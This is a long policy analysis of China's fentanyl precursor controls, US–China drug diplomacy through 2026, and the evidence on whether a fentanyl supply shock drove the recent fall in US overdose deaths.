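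National figures do not supply the missing information. China seized 550.6 tonnes of drug-related precursors in 2025, but the total reported at Wei's briefing is not broken down by drug. Police solved 27,000 drug cases that year, 27.6 percent fewer than the year before, and arrests fell by a third. Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close counter-narcotics communication, cooperation* (2026) mentions several nationwide campaigns against smuggling precursors abroad, but not how many people were taken to court as a result.

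China also benefited from police cooperation. In April 2026 US immigration officers sent back a man surnamed Han, whom China wanted for drug smuggling. Chinese authorities called him the first drug fugitive the United States had handed over in recent years. In July the United States returned a suspect in the kidnapping and killing of Chinese citizens abroad. China's cooperation with Australia had rested on a similar exchange. Washington gives up less by returning suspects than by cutting tariffs, and it does not have to drop an unrelated human rights sanction.

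### Washington's finding

The US government gave a mixed assessment of China in September 2026. In a determination sent to Congress on September 15, Trump named China as one of 23 major drug-producing or transit countries. It was China's fourth consecutive year on this Majors List. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on Major Drug Transit or Major Illicit Drug Producing Countries* (2025) had also named it.

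The New Indian Express' *US lists India, China and Pakistan among 23 major drug transit* (2026) reports that, according to the determination, geography, commerce and economics can put a country on the list even if its government has taken "robust and diligent" measures against drugs. India was also listed, and in the same document Trump welcomed its work against illicit opium poppies.

A separate, harsher finding is that a country has failed to make substantial efforts over the past year. Trump applied it to Afghanistan, Bolivia, Myanmar and Colombia but not to China, according to *Determinación Presidencial sobre países narcotraficantes* (Guarisma, 2026). By leaving China out, the US government in effect accepted that China had done something, though not that it had done enough. Fortune reports that Washington was still urging Beijing to act more aggressively against the flow of unregulated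 precursors. China announced its two additional chemicals a week after the determination and only days before the summit, so it is impossible to tell whether the determination or the summit prompted the announcement.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they spoke for an hour and praised each other warmly, though their disputes over technology continued. The talks brought no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Unlike the three earlier meetings, this one came with no publicised addition to the permit list.

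Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed fentanyl and that much less of it was reaching the United States. RIA Novosti quotes him as saying that the amount arriving by sea had fallen by 97 percent. Even if that figure is right, it is weak evidence about China's controls, because the chemicals that Mexican groups buy from China go to Mexico first, and the groups send most of their fentanyl across the land border. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before the trade truce was due to expire.

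## What the controls did to supply and deaths

Researchers have linked Chinese controls to two declines in American overdose deaths. The first, in 2019, was small and lasted a few months. The second began in 2023 and has been longer and far larger. A shortage of fentanyl probably explains part of the second decline, but nobody has shown that the Chinese government caused the shortage.

### The 2019 rule

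In May 2025, the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research group, estimated that the class-wide rule had saved as many as 947 American lives. It found that the street price of fentanyl rose briefly after the rule took effect and that fentanyl deaths fell by up to 25 percent over three to five months, according to The Star's *China’s 2019 fentanyl embargo led to drop in US overdoses, study finds* (2025).

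The estimate depends on how users respond to price. A 1 percent price rise was associated with a drop of as much as 4 percent in the monthly growth rate of fentanyl deaths, which is a strong response for an addictive drug.

China Daily quoted Marcus Noland of the institute as saying the rule "reduced overdoses by roughly 25 percent" for a limited time. That figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 947 lives saved. About 34,000 Americans died of fentanyl overdoses in 2019, or nearly 2,900 a month, so a 25 percent cut lasting three months would have saved more than 2,000 people. The 25 percent is probably the peak effect rather than the average.

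The rule plausibly had some effect, since parcels from China and open online advertisements both fell around the same time. But the American law on postal data was already reducing direct shipments, so some of the rule's estimated effect may be due to that law.

The institute also looked at China's suspension of cooperation in August 2022 and found no significant effect on the supply or use of fentanyl. By then Mexican groups were making the drug, often from chemicals that China did not control, so there was probably little Chinese enforcement for the suspension to end.

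### The case for a supply shock

In January 2026, *Science* published *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, by Kasey Vangelov, Keith Humphreys, Jonathan Caulkins, Harold Pollack, Bryce Pardo and Peter Reuter. They argue that fentanyl suddenly became scarce in mid-2023, and that this is a major reason deaths began to fall.

Their first evidence is purity. Drug dealers who run short often dilute what they have instead of charging more, so a shortage can appear in the product before it appears in the price. The average purity of the fentanyl powder that American authorities seized peaked at about 25 percent in 2023 and was down to about 11 percent by the end of 2024, according to Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*. The fentanyl content of counterfeit pills fell too, as Caulkins and Reuter wrote in *What’s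 behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*

Seizures also declined. Forensic laboratories reported 37 percent fewer in the second half of 2024 than in the first half of 2023, when the number peaked. The DEA seized 29,000 kilograms in 2023 and 23,000 in 2024, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews. Seizures can also fall because police search less. A senior American drug official has said this happened after the Trump administration moved thousands of agents to immigration work, but that was in 2025, after the period the study covers.

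The researchers also searched Reddit for complaints of a fentanyl "drought". The complaints jumped in July 2023 and continued until moderators temporarily banned posts about shortages, then surged again when the ban ended in mid-2024. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit users are not typical of people who take fentanyl, but the posts came from buyers and police priorities did not affect them.

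Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that weaker powder does not mean less powder, since dealers may be selling as many bags as before. That is right, but the same number of bags at half the strength contains half as much of the fentanyl that kills people.

### Canada, and the link to China

Vangelov and colleagues compared the United States with Canada to find out where the shortage began. Mexican groups supply most of the fentanyl in the United States, while Canadian groups make most of Canada's. A crackdown on the Mexican border should therefore have had little effect in Canada. But opioid deaths there began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, along with ambulance calls and hospital admissions for opioid poisoning. Canadian laboratories also found that dealers were replacing fentanyl with analogues, which suggests that fentanyl was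 scarce.

Fentanyl makers in both countries buy precursors from China. Caulkins inferred from this that something had happened in China, "whether it was official action or otherwise" (Washington Examiner, *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*). The paper says only that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

The dates are the main difficulty. Deaths began to fall in the summer of 2023, months before the Woodside summit, when China had suspended drug cooperation and controlled only two fentanyl precursors. Humphreys suggests that China may have started its crackdown before announcing it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). Felbab-Brown doubts this, because relations were bad that summer and Beijing would have wanted to advertise its enforcement. Her objection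 is persuasive, because China was bargaining over the forensic institute at the time and a secret crackdown would have given up its best leverage for nothing in return.

The American sanctions and indictments of April and June 2023 might also have made sellers cautious without any order from Beijing, though the only evidence for this is the timing.

China's role is more plausible in 2024, when deaths fell fastest. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the Inquirer that between October 2023 and August 2025 the government closed 286 companies and made more than 500 delete information about chemical sales. The DEA reported in 2025 that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of foreign customers and that many Mexican fentanyl cooks were struggling to get key precursors. The DEA's report is more convincing than the embassy's figures because the agency has no obvious reason to flatter Beijing.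 But enforcement was patchy. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei said that some companies had left the business after 2023, but that selling controlled chemicals to customers, including those in Mexico, was still "not much trouble".

In the Brookings essay *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026), Reuter himself and his co-author write that the *Science* paper "strongly suggested" a supply shock but proposed a Chinese cause "less certainly". Liu similarly told Congress that Chinese controls may have contributed but that this is not a settled fact.

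### A test by region

In September 2026 a rival team, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, challenged both the supply shock and the Chinese link in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. They rebuilt the purity figures from a DEA chart and compared them with deaths in each of the four main regions of the United States. If purity drives deaths, deaths should rise and fall with it.

| Region | Change in monthly death rate while purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change while purity more than halved (October 2023 to September 2024) |
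| --- | --- | --- |
| Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| South | −15% | −47% |
| West | +9% | −44% |

Deaths rose with purity only in the West. In this reconstruction, purity was still almost 26 percent in September 2023, so deaths began to fall nationally before the fentanyl got weaker.

The original paper reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths from January 2019 to October 2024. (A correlation of 1 would mean they moved in perfect step, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.) Dasgupta and colleagues found that consumer price inflation had a correlation of 0.63 with overdose deaths, although inflation doesn't cause them. Two things that rise and fall over the same few years will be correlated whether or not one causes the other.

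To get round this, they used a model that removes each series' trend and momentum, and tested whether unexpected changes in purity coincided with unexpected changes in deaths. They found no statistically significant link in any region while purity was rising, but they did find one in the Northeast and Midwest while it was falling. They concluded that purity alone cannot explain the national decline.

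That conclusion is sound, but their results are more favorable to the supply-shock theory than they suggest. The correction that removed the trends also reversed the relationship between inflation and deaths. The relationship between purity and deaths remained positive in all four regions and both periods, though it was usually too weak to distinguish from chance. The periods were only 15 and 12 months long, so the tests could easily have missed a real effect.

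Purity fell by 13.5 percentage points between October 2023 and September 2024. Based on their estimates of each point's effect, that drop would account for between a fifth and two fifths of the fall in deaths, depending on the region. This rough calculation has a wide margin of error and ignores delayed effects, but the estimated share is substantial.

The purity data are a more serious problem. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA focused its testing on wholesale seizures of more than 800 grams, which are usually purer than what users buy, so some of the peak may come from a change in what the agency tested. The sample is also uneven across regions. In 2023, 44 percent of the powder tested came from the South and only 14 percent from the West.

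Urine tests avoid that problem. In a CDC report, *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026) used results from patients in addiction treatment. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations fell by 38 percent in the Northeast, 34 percent in the Midwest and 65 percent in the South. In the West they fell by 59 percent by the third quarter of 2024. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* found a decline in the Chicago area too. People who take less of the drug also have less in their urine, so these results can't distinguish a shortage from a change in habits. But they make it unlikely that the fall in purity was just an accident of police sampling.

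The Canadian comparison is complicated because deaths did not always rise and fall with fentanyl purity. In Toronto, opioid deaths peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, while purity stayed high into early 2024. In British Columbia, stronger fentanyl generally went with more deaths, but the strength of the relationship varied greatly between districts, and in some, stronger fentanyl went with fewer deaths.

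### Rival explanations

Each of the main explanations implies something different about when and where deaths should have fallen.

| Explanation | When deaths should fall | Where they should fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese action on precursors | After enforcement tightened, mostly from November 2023 | The United States and Canada together |
| Easier access to naloxone | After September 2023 | Where more people carry it, with no new fall in Canada |
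| More treatment with buprenorphine | Gradually after January 2023 | Where more patients receive it |
| Fewer people at risk | Gradually, over years | First in the East, where fentanyl arrived first |
| Trouble among Mexican groups | After September 2024 | The United States, much less in Canada |
| Sedatives mixed into fentanyl | As the mixtures spread | From east to west |
| Recovery from the pandemic | As normal life returned | Everywhere, and for other drugs too |

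In March 2023 American regulators approved naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, for sale without a prescription. It reached shops in about September, after deaths had begun to fall. Midgette and Reuter report that only about 9 percent of pharmacies stocked it early on, and that Canada had made it available in 2016. They also report that ambulance calls involving naloxone fell by 25 to 30 percent between 2022 and 2025, and argue that overdoses should not have dropped so much if naloxone were simply saving more of the people who overdosed. But someone who revives a friend at home may never call an ambulance, so calls could fall even if overdoses did not.

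Treatment explains the fall in deaths less well. In January 2023 Congress removed a special registration that doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. Over the next year the number of people prescribing it each month rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000, but the number of patients hardly changed.

The number of people at risk has been shrinking for years, because many users have died and fewer young people are starting. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* (Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 110,000 more people would have died of opioid overdoses from 2016 to 2023 if that population had stayed the same size. Until recently, the spread of fentanyl hid this effect by raising each user's risk. Once fentanyl had replaced heroin almost everywhere, the risk stopped rising and the effect of the smaller population became visible in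 total deaths. *Structural Drivers of the Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths in the US* (Stringfellow, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of the epidemic.

The timing across states supports them. In *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, Dasgupta (2026) counts 45 states where the death rate peaked before mid-2023. In 25 of them the peak came in 2020 or 2021, too early for any event in China in 2023 to explain it. The speed of the later fall is harder to explain with this theory, because a population that shrinks slowly shouldn't produce a sudden change across the country. In *Decline in US Drug Overdose Deaths by Region, Substance, and Demographics*, Post, Ciccarone and colleagues (2025) identify August 2023 as the national turning point. Midgette and Reuter note that deaths then fell faster in states already past their peak and began falling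 in states where they had still been rising.

Changes in the drug mix may have helped reduce deaths. The share of fentanyl powder containing xylazine, an animal tranquilliser, rose from about 20 percent in early 2022 to almost 40 percent two years later. Xylazine causes severe wounds and heavy sleep, and many users dislike it. In one set of interviews in two Midwestern cities, 46 of 52 people said they had responded by using less, changing how they took the drug or stopping. Xylazine also spread from east to west, as the decline in deaths did. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, so it is weak evidence of how many lives the change saved.

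The Sinaloa cartel's civil war and the enforcement under Trump and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, came too late to start the decline in deaths. The war broke out in September 2024, more than a year after deaths began to fall, and both presidents took office after that. Caulkins thinks their enforcement may help explain why the shortage has lasted longer than he expected, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026).

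Recovery from the pandemic also has a weakness as an explanation for the fall in fentanyl deaths, because a general improvement in American life should have reduced other overdose deaths too. Overdose deaths that did not involve fentanyl have stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018.

Prices don't show whether supply or demand fell. Reuter told EMS1 that there is little sign of falling demand, because fentanyl has not become cheaper. But it has not become more expensive either, as would be expected in a shortage. Dilution could hide a price rise, since a user who pays the same for a weaker bag pays more for the fentanyl in it. Supply and demand could also have fallen together, leaving prices steady.

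The most likely explanation for the fall in deaths is that the number of people at risk declined slowly, starting earlier in the East, and a shortage made deaths fall much faster in late 2023 and 2024. China probably contributed to the shortage, but how much is unknown. The evidence that China started the decline is weak.

### Will the trade move to India?

If Chinese precursors did become scarce, traffickers could use up stockpiles, make fentanyl from other chemicals or buy from another country. Petrova names India as a possible new source. It is an obvious candidate because its drug enforcement is weaker, and China's export permit rules do not stop an Indian company from selling the same chemicals to Mexico.

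Earlier controls give sceptics good reason to expect the fentanyl shock to fade. When the United States tightened its rules on methamphetamine precursors in the 2000s, the drug became scarcer for some months, then more available and more potent than before. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that opposes the drug war, also treats the shock as temporary. Filter adds that disruption often brings new dangers, such as nitazenes and medetomidine, as dealers look for substitutes.

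So far, though, the national death toll has not rebounded. Caulkins says he does not know why. "Why the heck haven't they been able to figure out another source?" he asked. Smaller demand may have made the search less worthwhile, or the shortage may have depended less on China than his paper proposed.

Reuter replies to the sceptics that even a temporary disruption can be worthwhile. Supply controls sometimes work "by enough, and for long enough, to save lives", he said in Maryland Today's *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*. There is some historical support for this view. After Turkey banned opium growing in 1971 and police broke up the French Connection smuggling network, heroin prices in Washington, DC, quadrupled in about a year, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Fentanyl at the Gates*. A heroin shortage in Australia in the early 2000s coincided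 with a 60 percent fall in opioid overdose deaths. Methamphetamine use rose there immediately afterwards, but Reuter maintains that the benefits were still substantial.

The arithmetic supports his view even if each success is brief. At the 2025 death rate, a disruption that reduced synthetic-opioid deaths by a tenth for only three months would save about 950 people, roughly as many as the Peterson Institute's highest estimate for 2019. To repeat that, China would have to keep finding and controlling new chemicals. If the trade did move to India, Washington would need a similar agreement there.

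### The latest figures

According to Dasgupta, an estimated 66,937 Americans died of drug overdoses in the twelve months to April 2026, 40 percent below the peak of 112,418 in the twelve months to August 2023. The decline is slowing. Jennings reports that deaths fell by 24 percent from 2023 to 2024, but by 12 percent in the year to March 2026.

The West is the main worry. Fentanyl concentrations in patients' urine there more than tripled between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, to about 50 percent above their level at the start of 2023. Deaths have also risen in several western states since late 2024. Tanz and colleagues link the change to a switch from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of the region's fentanyl deaths with evidence of powder rose by 74 percent, while the share with evidence of pills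 fell by 72 percent.

The rebound in the West happened while China was adding chemicals to its North American permit list. A shortage of Chinese precursors should affect every region that depends on Mexican fentanyl, so the rebound suggests either that some producers have found enough ingredients again or that local markets matter more than the national totals show.

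## Why China cooperated when it did

China gains little at home from stopping a drug trade that kills people in another country. But it has acted against the trade several times since 2016, each time doing much less than the United States wanted. Political scientists have found similar patterns in disputes over river pollution, whaling and alliance spending. Their work helps explain why China acted, and why it was more willing to offer new rules than arrests.

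### Harm that runs one way

Rivals often cooperate through reciprocity. When two countries tax each other's exports, both lose, so each can offer to cut its tariffs if the other does the same, and restore them if the other cheats. Each government has something the other wants on the same issue.

Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, uses "suasion game" for cases in which interests or power are very unequal. One government badly wants cooperation and the other does not need it. The less concerned government has no reason to change its policy, so the other must persuade it with a threat or a reward, or do most of the work itself. In NATO, one of Martin's examples, the United States was so much stronger than its allies that it contributed a disproportionate share of the alliance's resources.

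Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, apply similar reasoning to harm that crosses borders. Countries that harm each other tend to make narrow agreements, in which each restrains itself as long as the other does. A country downstream of a polluter has no matching harm to stop in return, so it has to bring in some other issue. Strong victims tend to use sanctions, while weak ones tend to pay the country causing the harm.

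In their three cases, the United States threatened whaling nations with sanctions, rich countries paid poorer ones to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Netherlands and other countries on the Rhine helped pay France to put less salt into the river.

The United States is downstream of China in the fentanyl trade and has no comparable export to China that it could offer to stop. Zha mentions North American cannabis, which travelling Chinese students bring home, as a possible candidate. But the Chinese narcotics commission's 2019 report counted only 252 kilograms of it in 268 cases, far too little to trade for action on fentanyl.

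Washington has therefore linked fentanyl to other issues, offering China a reward at Woodside in 2023 and imposing tariffs in 2025. The reward was the removal of an earlier punishment, sanctions imposed over the treatment of the Uyghurs. According to National Review, Washington had never lifted such sanctions before. Mitchell and Keilbach's rule about strong and weak victims does not clearly predict either choice, because the United States is strong enough to punish China and China is strong enough to retaliate.

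### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose full control of fentanyl precursors puts a burden of 4 units on China, 1 from issuing the rules and 3 from enforcing them. Control brings China a benefit of 1 and the United States a benefit of 20. Together the two countries would gain 17, but China alone would lose 3, so it will act only if it receives compensation of at least 3. The United States would gain from giving any compensation below 20, so there is plenty of room for a deal.

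The two countries can also bargain over a wide range of payments, from 3, which leaves the whole joint gain to the United States, to 20, which gives it all to China. Each time an American president calls fentanyl a national emergency, China learns something about how much the United States might pay. *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, a joint brief by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Brookings, reports that some American analysts consider requests for Chinese help a trap for this reason.

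A threat can replace the payment. If a tariff costs China at least 3 and Washington will lift it in return for full control, China has at least as much reason to act as a payment of 3 would give it. This works only if the tariff depends on what China does, and the tariffs of early 2025 met that condition only loosely. According to Zha, they were to last until the United States certified that it was satisfied with China's cooperation, but Washington set no specific measures for China to meet.

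The timing of a concession matters as much as its size. Suppose unenforced rules benefit neither country, and Washington makes a concession worth 3 as soon as China announces the rules.

| China's choice | Result for China | Result for the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the rules but do not enforce them | 3 − 1 = 2 | −3 |
| Announce the rules and enforce them | 3 + 1 − 4 = 0 | 20 − 3 = 17 |

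China does best by announcing the rules without enforcing them. A larger payment would not change this, because China would receive it whether or not it enforced the rules and would still be better off by 2 if it did not.

Washington can solve this problem by giving the reward in two parts. Once China has issued the rules, it loses another 3 and gains 1 by enforcing them, so Washington has to hold back at least 2 until it sees enforcement. It could give 1 when China issues the rules and 2 when China enforces them, for the same total of 3.

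That only works if Washington can tell whether China is enforcing the rules. If Washington would notice a failure only half the time, China could do nothing and still expect to get, on average, half of what Washington offers for enforcement. Washington would then have to offer 4 instead of 2, or 8 if it would notice only a quarter of the time. Washington therefore has to offer more for a deal because China does not disclose how many export permits it refuses.

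The environmental cases had the same problem. Mitchell and Keilbach cite research finding that the Rhine agreement had only a small effect on what France did. In the ozone case, donors paid over many years, which let them threaten to stop. Washington similarly held something back at Busan, but not at Woodside.

Now suppose the two countries quarrel, perhaps over Taiwan, and suspending cooperation is worth 5 to China as a way of punishing Washington. The payment would have to reach 8 to cover the loss of 3 and the 5 that China gives up by continuing to cooperate. The United States would still gain 12 after the payment. A deal becomes impossible only if the suspension is worth more than 17 to China. In practice, a deal would fail at a much lower value, because an American president could not easily have rewarded Beijing in August 2022, while Chinese forces were holding exercises around Taiwan.

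The example simplifies by treating China as a single decision-maker. A tariff cut helps exporters, but county officials have to carry out the inspections, so Beijing would need to pressure or reward those officials.

The American benefit of 20 is the most doubtful number. If traffickers quickly switched to other chemicals, control might be worth only 2 to the United States. That is less than China's loss of 3, so no payment could leave both countries better off.

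*The CCP's Role in the Fentanyl Crisis* (2024), a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that cutting the supply of Chinese chemicals has a large benefit. It points to early 2020, when China locked down Wuhan and other cities in Hubei and Hebei because of Covid-19. Mexican producers ran short of chemicals and fentanyl prices soared, as if the United States had found an "off switch". But American overdose deaths rose sharply that year. A lockdown also closes the whole chemical industry, which no drug regulator could do for long.

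### Four explanations

Analysts and politicians have offered four main explanations for China's conduct. China may do little because fentanyl threatens it less than it threatens the United States. It may give or withhold help because of other disputes, it may lack the means to police its chemical industry, or it may deliberately support the trade. The table shows whether each explanation could account for the main episodes by itself.

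| Episode | Unequal threat | Issue linkage | Weak regulatory capacity | Deliberate state support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class-wide rule, 2019 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Little action against precursor sellers, 2019 to 2022 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation suspended, August 2022 | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Woodside and the new controls of 2024 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Few known prosecutions of precursor sellers in 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
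| Two precursors and all nitazenes controlled, mid-2025 | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Export permit list, November 2025 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Three chemicals added in May 2026 and two in September, after the tariff ended | No | Partly | No | No |

Unequal threat explains why China makes less effort on fentanyl than on methamphetamine, which many more of its own people use. But it cannot explain why Chinese policy changed direction twice, because the threat to China stayed much the same. China had no fentanyl epidemic when it controlled all fentanyl-related drugs as a class in 2019, when it suspended cooperation in 2022 or when it resumed cooperation in 2023.

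The best explanation for those changes is issue linkage, Felbab-Brown's thesis that China helps governments with which it has or wants good relations. The thesis fits mid-2025 less well, when China placed controls on two more precursors and the nitazenes while the fentanyl tariff was at its peak. Perhaps Beijing wanted to protect the trade truce it had reached in May. But if American pressure can explain both Chinese refusals and Chinese help, the thesis becomes hard to test.

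Linkage also doesn't explain why enforcement was weak in 2024. Relations had improved and Washington had made concessions, but China still reported no convictions of fentanyl precursor sellers. Based on the worked example, a possible reason is that China could easily show goodwill by issuing rules, while enforcing them would have been a much greater burden.

Weak inspection capacity explains how so many sellers stay in business, but it doesn't explain why China stopped cooperating in August 2022 and resumed in November 2023, because that capacity did not change suddenly on either date.

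China can also act quickly against a company that the Americans have already identified. Liu cites Hubei Aoks, a chemical company that American prosecutors indicted in November 2024 over fentanyl precursors and xylazine. China's police ministry told the US Justice Department that it had made arrests and dissolved the company. Liu warns against generalising from one case, but this one suggests that China has less capacity to find sellers than to close them down, and American intelligence can help it find them.

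Nicholas Burns, then the American ambassador to China, gave Beijing more credit. According to Zha, Burns said in December 2024 that China had banned the export of 55 precursors and synthetic drugs since Woodside, and that police had acted against more than 300 Chinese citizens. These numbers weaken the claim that China only issued rules, but they do not show how many of those people had sold fentanyl precursors or what happened to them.

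### The case that Beijing supports the trade

The House Select Committee on the CCP made the most serious accusation in April 2024, that the Chinese state subsidises the export of fentanyl materials and owns part of the trade. Its investigators had collected 37,000 pieces of data on Chinese companies selling drugs online, examined government documents and contacted sellers undercover.

The main evidence concerns tax rebates. China charges companies value-added tax on goods during production and refunds some or all of it when they export them. The committee obtained materials showing that in 2018 the rebate system covered at least 17 drugs with no legitimate purpose, 14 of them fentanyl analogues. One was 3-methylfentanyl, which is so potent that it has reportedly been used as a chemical weapon.

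China restricted access to the web page in 2019, the year it controlled the whole fentanyl class. But the committee says that the government then extended the rebates to all fentanyl analogues and to precursors, and that a government website still listed the rebates in April 2024. A search found results for the Chinese word for fentanyl but not for the English one. The Japan Times (2024) reported the committee's conclusion that China was paying companies to export drugs that its own law prohibited.

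Many countries offer export rebates, which refund this kind of tax so that exporters do not have to add it to their prices abroad. World trade rules do not treat the refund as a subsidy if it is no larger than the tax. However, China sets different rates for different products and has cut them to discourage exports. It had no good reason to offer a rebate on a drug with no lawful use.

The website is evidence of the rebates exporters could claim, which may be very different from what they received. To collect a rebate on a banned analogue, a trafficker would have to tell Chinese customs officers what was in the parcel, and traffickers usually label it as something else. The committee did find documents in which companies boasted that their illicit products were tax exempt. The rebates probably matter more for unlisted precursors, which a seller can declare honestly.

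The sums are also small. If the precursor trade is worth $50 million a year, within Felbab-Brown's estimate of tens of millions, a full rebate at China's standard rate of 13 percent would be about $6.5 million. That could matter to a broker with thin profit margins, but a large state seeking wealth or waging a secret war would be unlikely to rely on it.

The committee made several other claims:

- Officials gave grants and awards to companies that openly sold illicit drugs, and provincial officials visited some of them and praised their contribution to the local economy.
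- Government bodies held shares in companies linked to trafficking, and a state prison owned one of them.
- Chinese security services warned the targets of American investigations after receiving requests for help.
- Censors blocked searches about domestic drug sales, such as "fentanyl" with "cash on delivery", but left advertisements for export alone.

The claim that officials warned suspects is the most damaging, because officials are unlikely to do that by accident. Corrupt officers could still have done it without any policy behind them. The grants and shareholdings are weaker evidence of intent, since Chinese local governments support and invest in a vast number of companies. The censorship fits unequal threat at least as well as deliberate support, because a government that cares mainly about its own drug users would censor the same searches.

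Michigan Public (2024) reported that drug policy experts already knew many of the findings, some of which Westhoff had described in 2019. National Review reported that the White House disputed the finding on subsidies, and suggested that the administration was worried about upsetting its new drug talks with Beijing. If so, besides making China more helpful, the talks had made Washington more cautious about accusing it.

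After Trump accused Beijing in November 2024 of being reluctant to fight trafficking, the Chinese embassy denied that China facilitates the supply of fentanyl to the United States, according to The Star's *China denies Trump's accusations of facilitating fentanyl supplies to US* (2024). The embassy's spokesman called such claims "completely contrary to the facts and reality" and pointed to the cooperation agreed with Biden. This response to Trump did not address the tax codes that the committee had found.

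As far as anyone outside the Chinese government can tell, the rebates have continued since the denials. Yates (2026), in written testimony to a House subcommittee, reported no public Chinese action to address the American complaints about them. Ending the rebates would be an easy way for China to answer the committee, because it would require no inspectors or arrests. China's failure to do so counts against it, although it may reflect neglect by tax officials more than any plan.

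Deliberate Chinese support for the fentanyl trade cannot explain the class-wide rule, the 2024 controls, the permit list or the closure of Hubei Aoks. A government trying to spread fentanyl would have had little reason to destroy the direct mail trade in 2019, when that trade was delivering the drug to American homes. The committee itself called the class-wide rule a positive development.

The committee is more convincing when it argues that China neglected enforcement. It reports that Chinese officials privately admitted to American officials that selling unlisted precursors was illegal if the seller was involved in drug trafficking, but denied it in public. China did not say so publicly until its November 2023 notice to industry, about half of which warned companies about the reach of American law enforcement. If the committee's account is right, Chinese police had a legal basis for more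 cases than Qin Gang's comparison with steel suggested, though they would still have had to prove what each seller knew.

### What China gains for itself

China itself gets a small benefit from controlling fentanyl precursors, and part of that benefit is reputational. In March 2025, while the United States was imposing tariffs, officials from China's foreign and police ministries held a briefing to defend the country's record and ask for credit. Fortune summed up their message in the headline *China says U.S. owes ‘big thank you’ on fentanyl, urges talks* (2025).

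Zha thinks the US and China could compete on this in a healthy way. Whichever country deals better with synthetic opioids, through medicine, regulation and policing, will set an example and gain influence abroad.

Reputation alone might explain some of the new rules. In the worked example, China loses 1 by announcing rules. If the announcement also brings goodwill worth 2, China will make it without any side payment. That could explain why it added chemicals in 2026, after the tariff had ended. But China would still have no reason to enforce the rules, since it would lose 3 by doing so and gain only 1. Goodwill would encourage enforcement only if foreigners could tell whether China was enforcing the rules and gave it credit for doing so.

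Washington can also make that goodwill worth less. It kept China on the Majors List after cooperation resumed, which weakened one of the few rewards it could offer without giving anything up.

China's other interest is in controlling new drugs at home. Zha cites a study of Chinese criminal cases from 2012 to 2017 that found 341 involving the supply of new psychoactive substances. The three main groups were fentanyl-class drugs, ketamine and synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants. Some sellers supplied Chinese buyers and others shipped abroad, including to the United States, Canada and Mexico. Police who learn to trace either trade can use the same methods against the other.

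China's interest in preventing drug use at home helps explain why it controlled all nitazenes in 2025, since people could use the finished drugs in China as well as America. It explains much less about China's cooperation on fentanyl precursors bound for Mexico, because people in China are unlikely to misuse precursors such as 4-piperidone.

If controlling precursors prevented more than 4 units of harm inside China, Beijing would both issue and enforce the rules without any payment. It took partial action against unlisted methamphetamine precursors after use of that drug had grown in China, which suggests that domestic harm does affect how much effort it makes.

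### Whether cooperation can stay out of politics

Zha argues that drug cooperation should continue whatever happens in trade and other disputes. He draws on the theory of functional cooperation, which holds that some government agencies can work with their foreign counterparts even when their leaders are at odds. These agencies have practical duties, such as protecting public health, that do not depend on settling larger political questions.

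The early history supports him. The DEA and China's police ministry began posting liaison officers in their embassies in the early 1990s, and Zha describes drug control as a bright spot in relations before synthetic opioids became the main cause of drug deaths. Fentanyl then made drug control, which specialists had handled, an issue for presidents. The 2022 suspension is strong evidence that politics can override functional cooperation, though the joint investigations that continued through the 2025 tariffs suggest that this doesn't always happen.

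In the worked example, China gains 5 by suspending cooperation during a quarrel. Zha's proposal would remove that gain, so what China loses by controlling precursors would fall from 8 to 3. China would have to give up a way of punishing Washington, and Washington would have to stop using tariffs to demand action on drugs.

If the two governments kept drugs completely separate from other issues, the United States could not offer concessions on those issues, a difficulty Zha does not resolve. Without such a side payment, control still leaves China 3 worse off. Zha's plan therefore works only if China's own interest in control is much larger than American officials assume. That may be why he spends so much of his article arguing that China has its own opioid problem.

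The CSIS brief reaches a related conclusion about cooperation between scientists, doctors, foundations and others outside government in rival countries. It finds that such work is safest and most effective where there is a strong case that it serves both countries' national interests. The brief draws on smallpox eradication, US–Soviet cooperation during the Cold War, and US–China work on HIV and Ebola.

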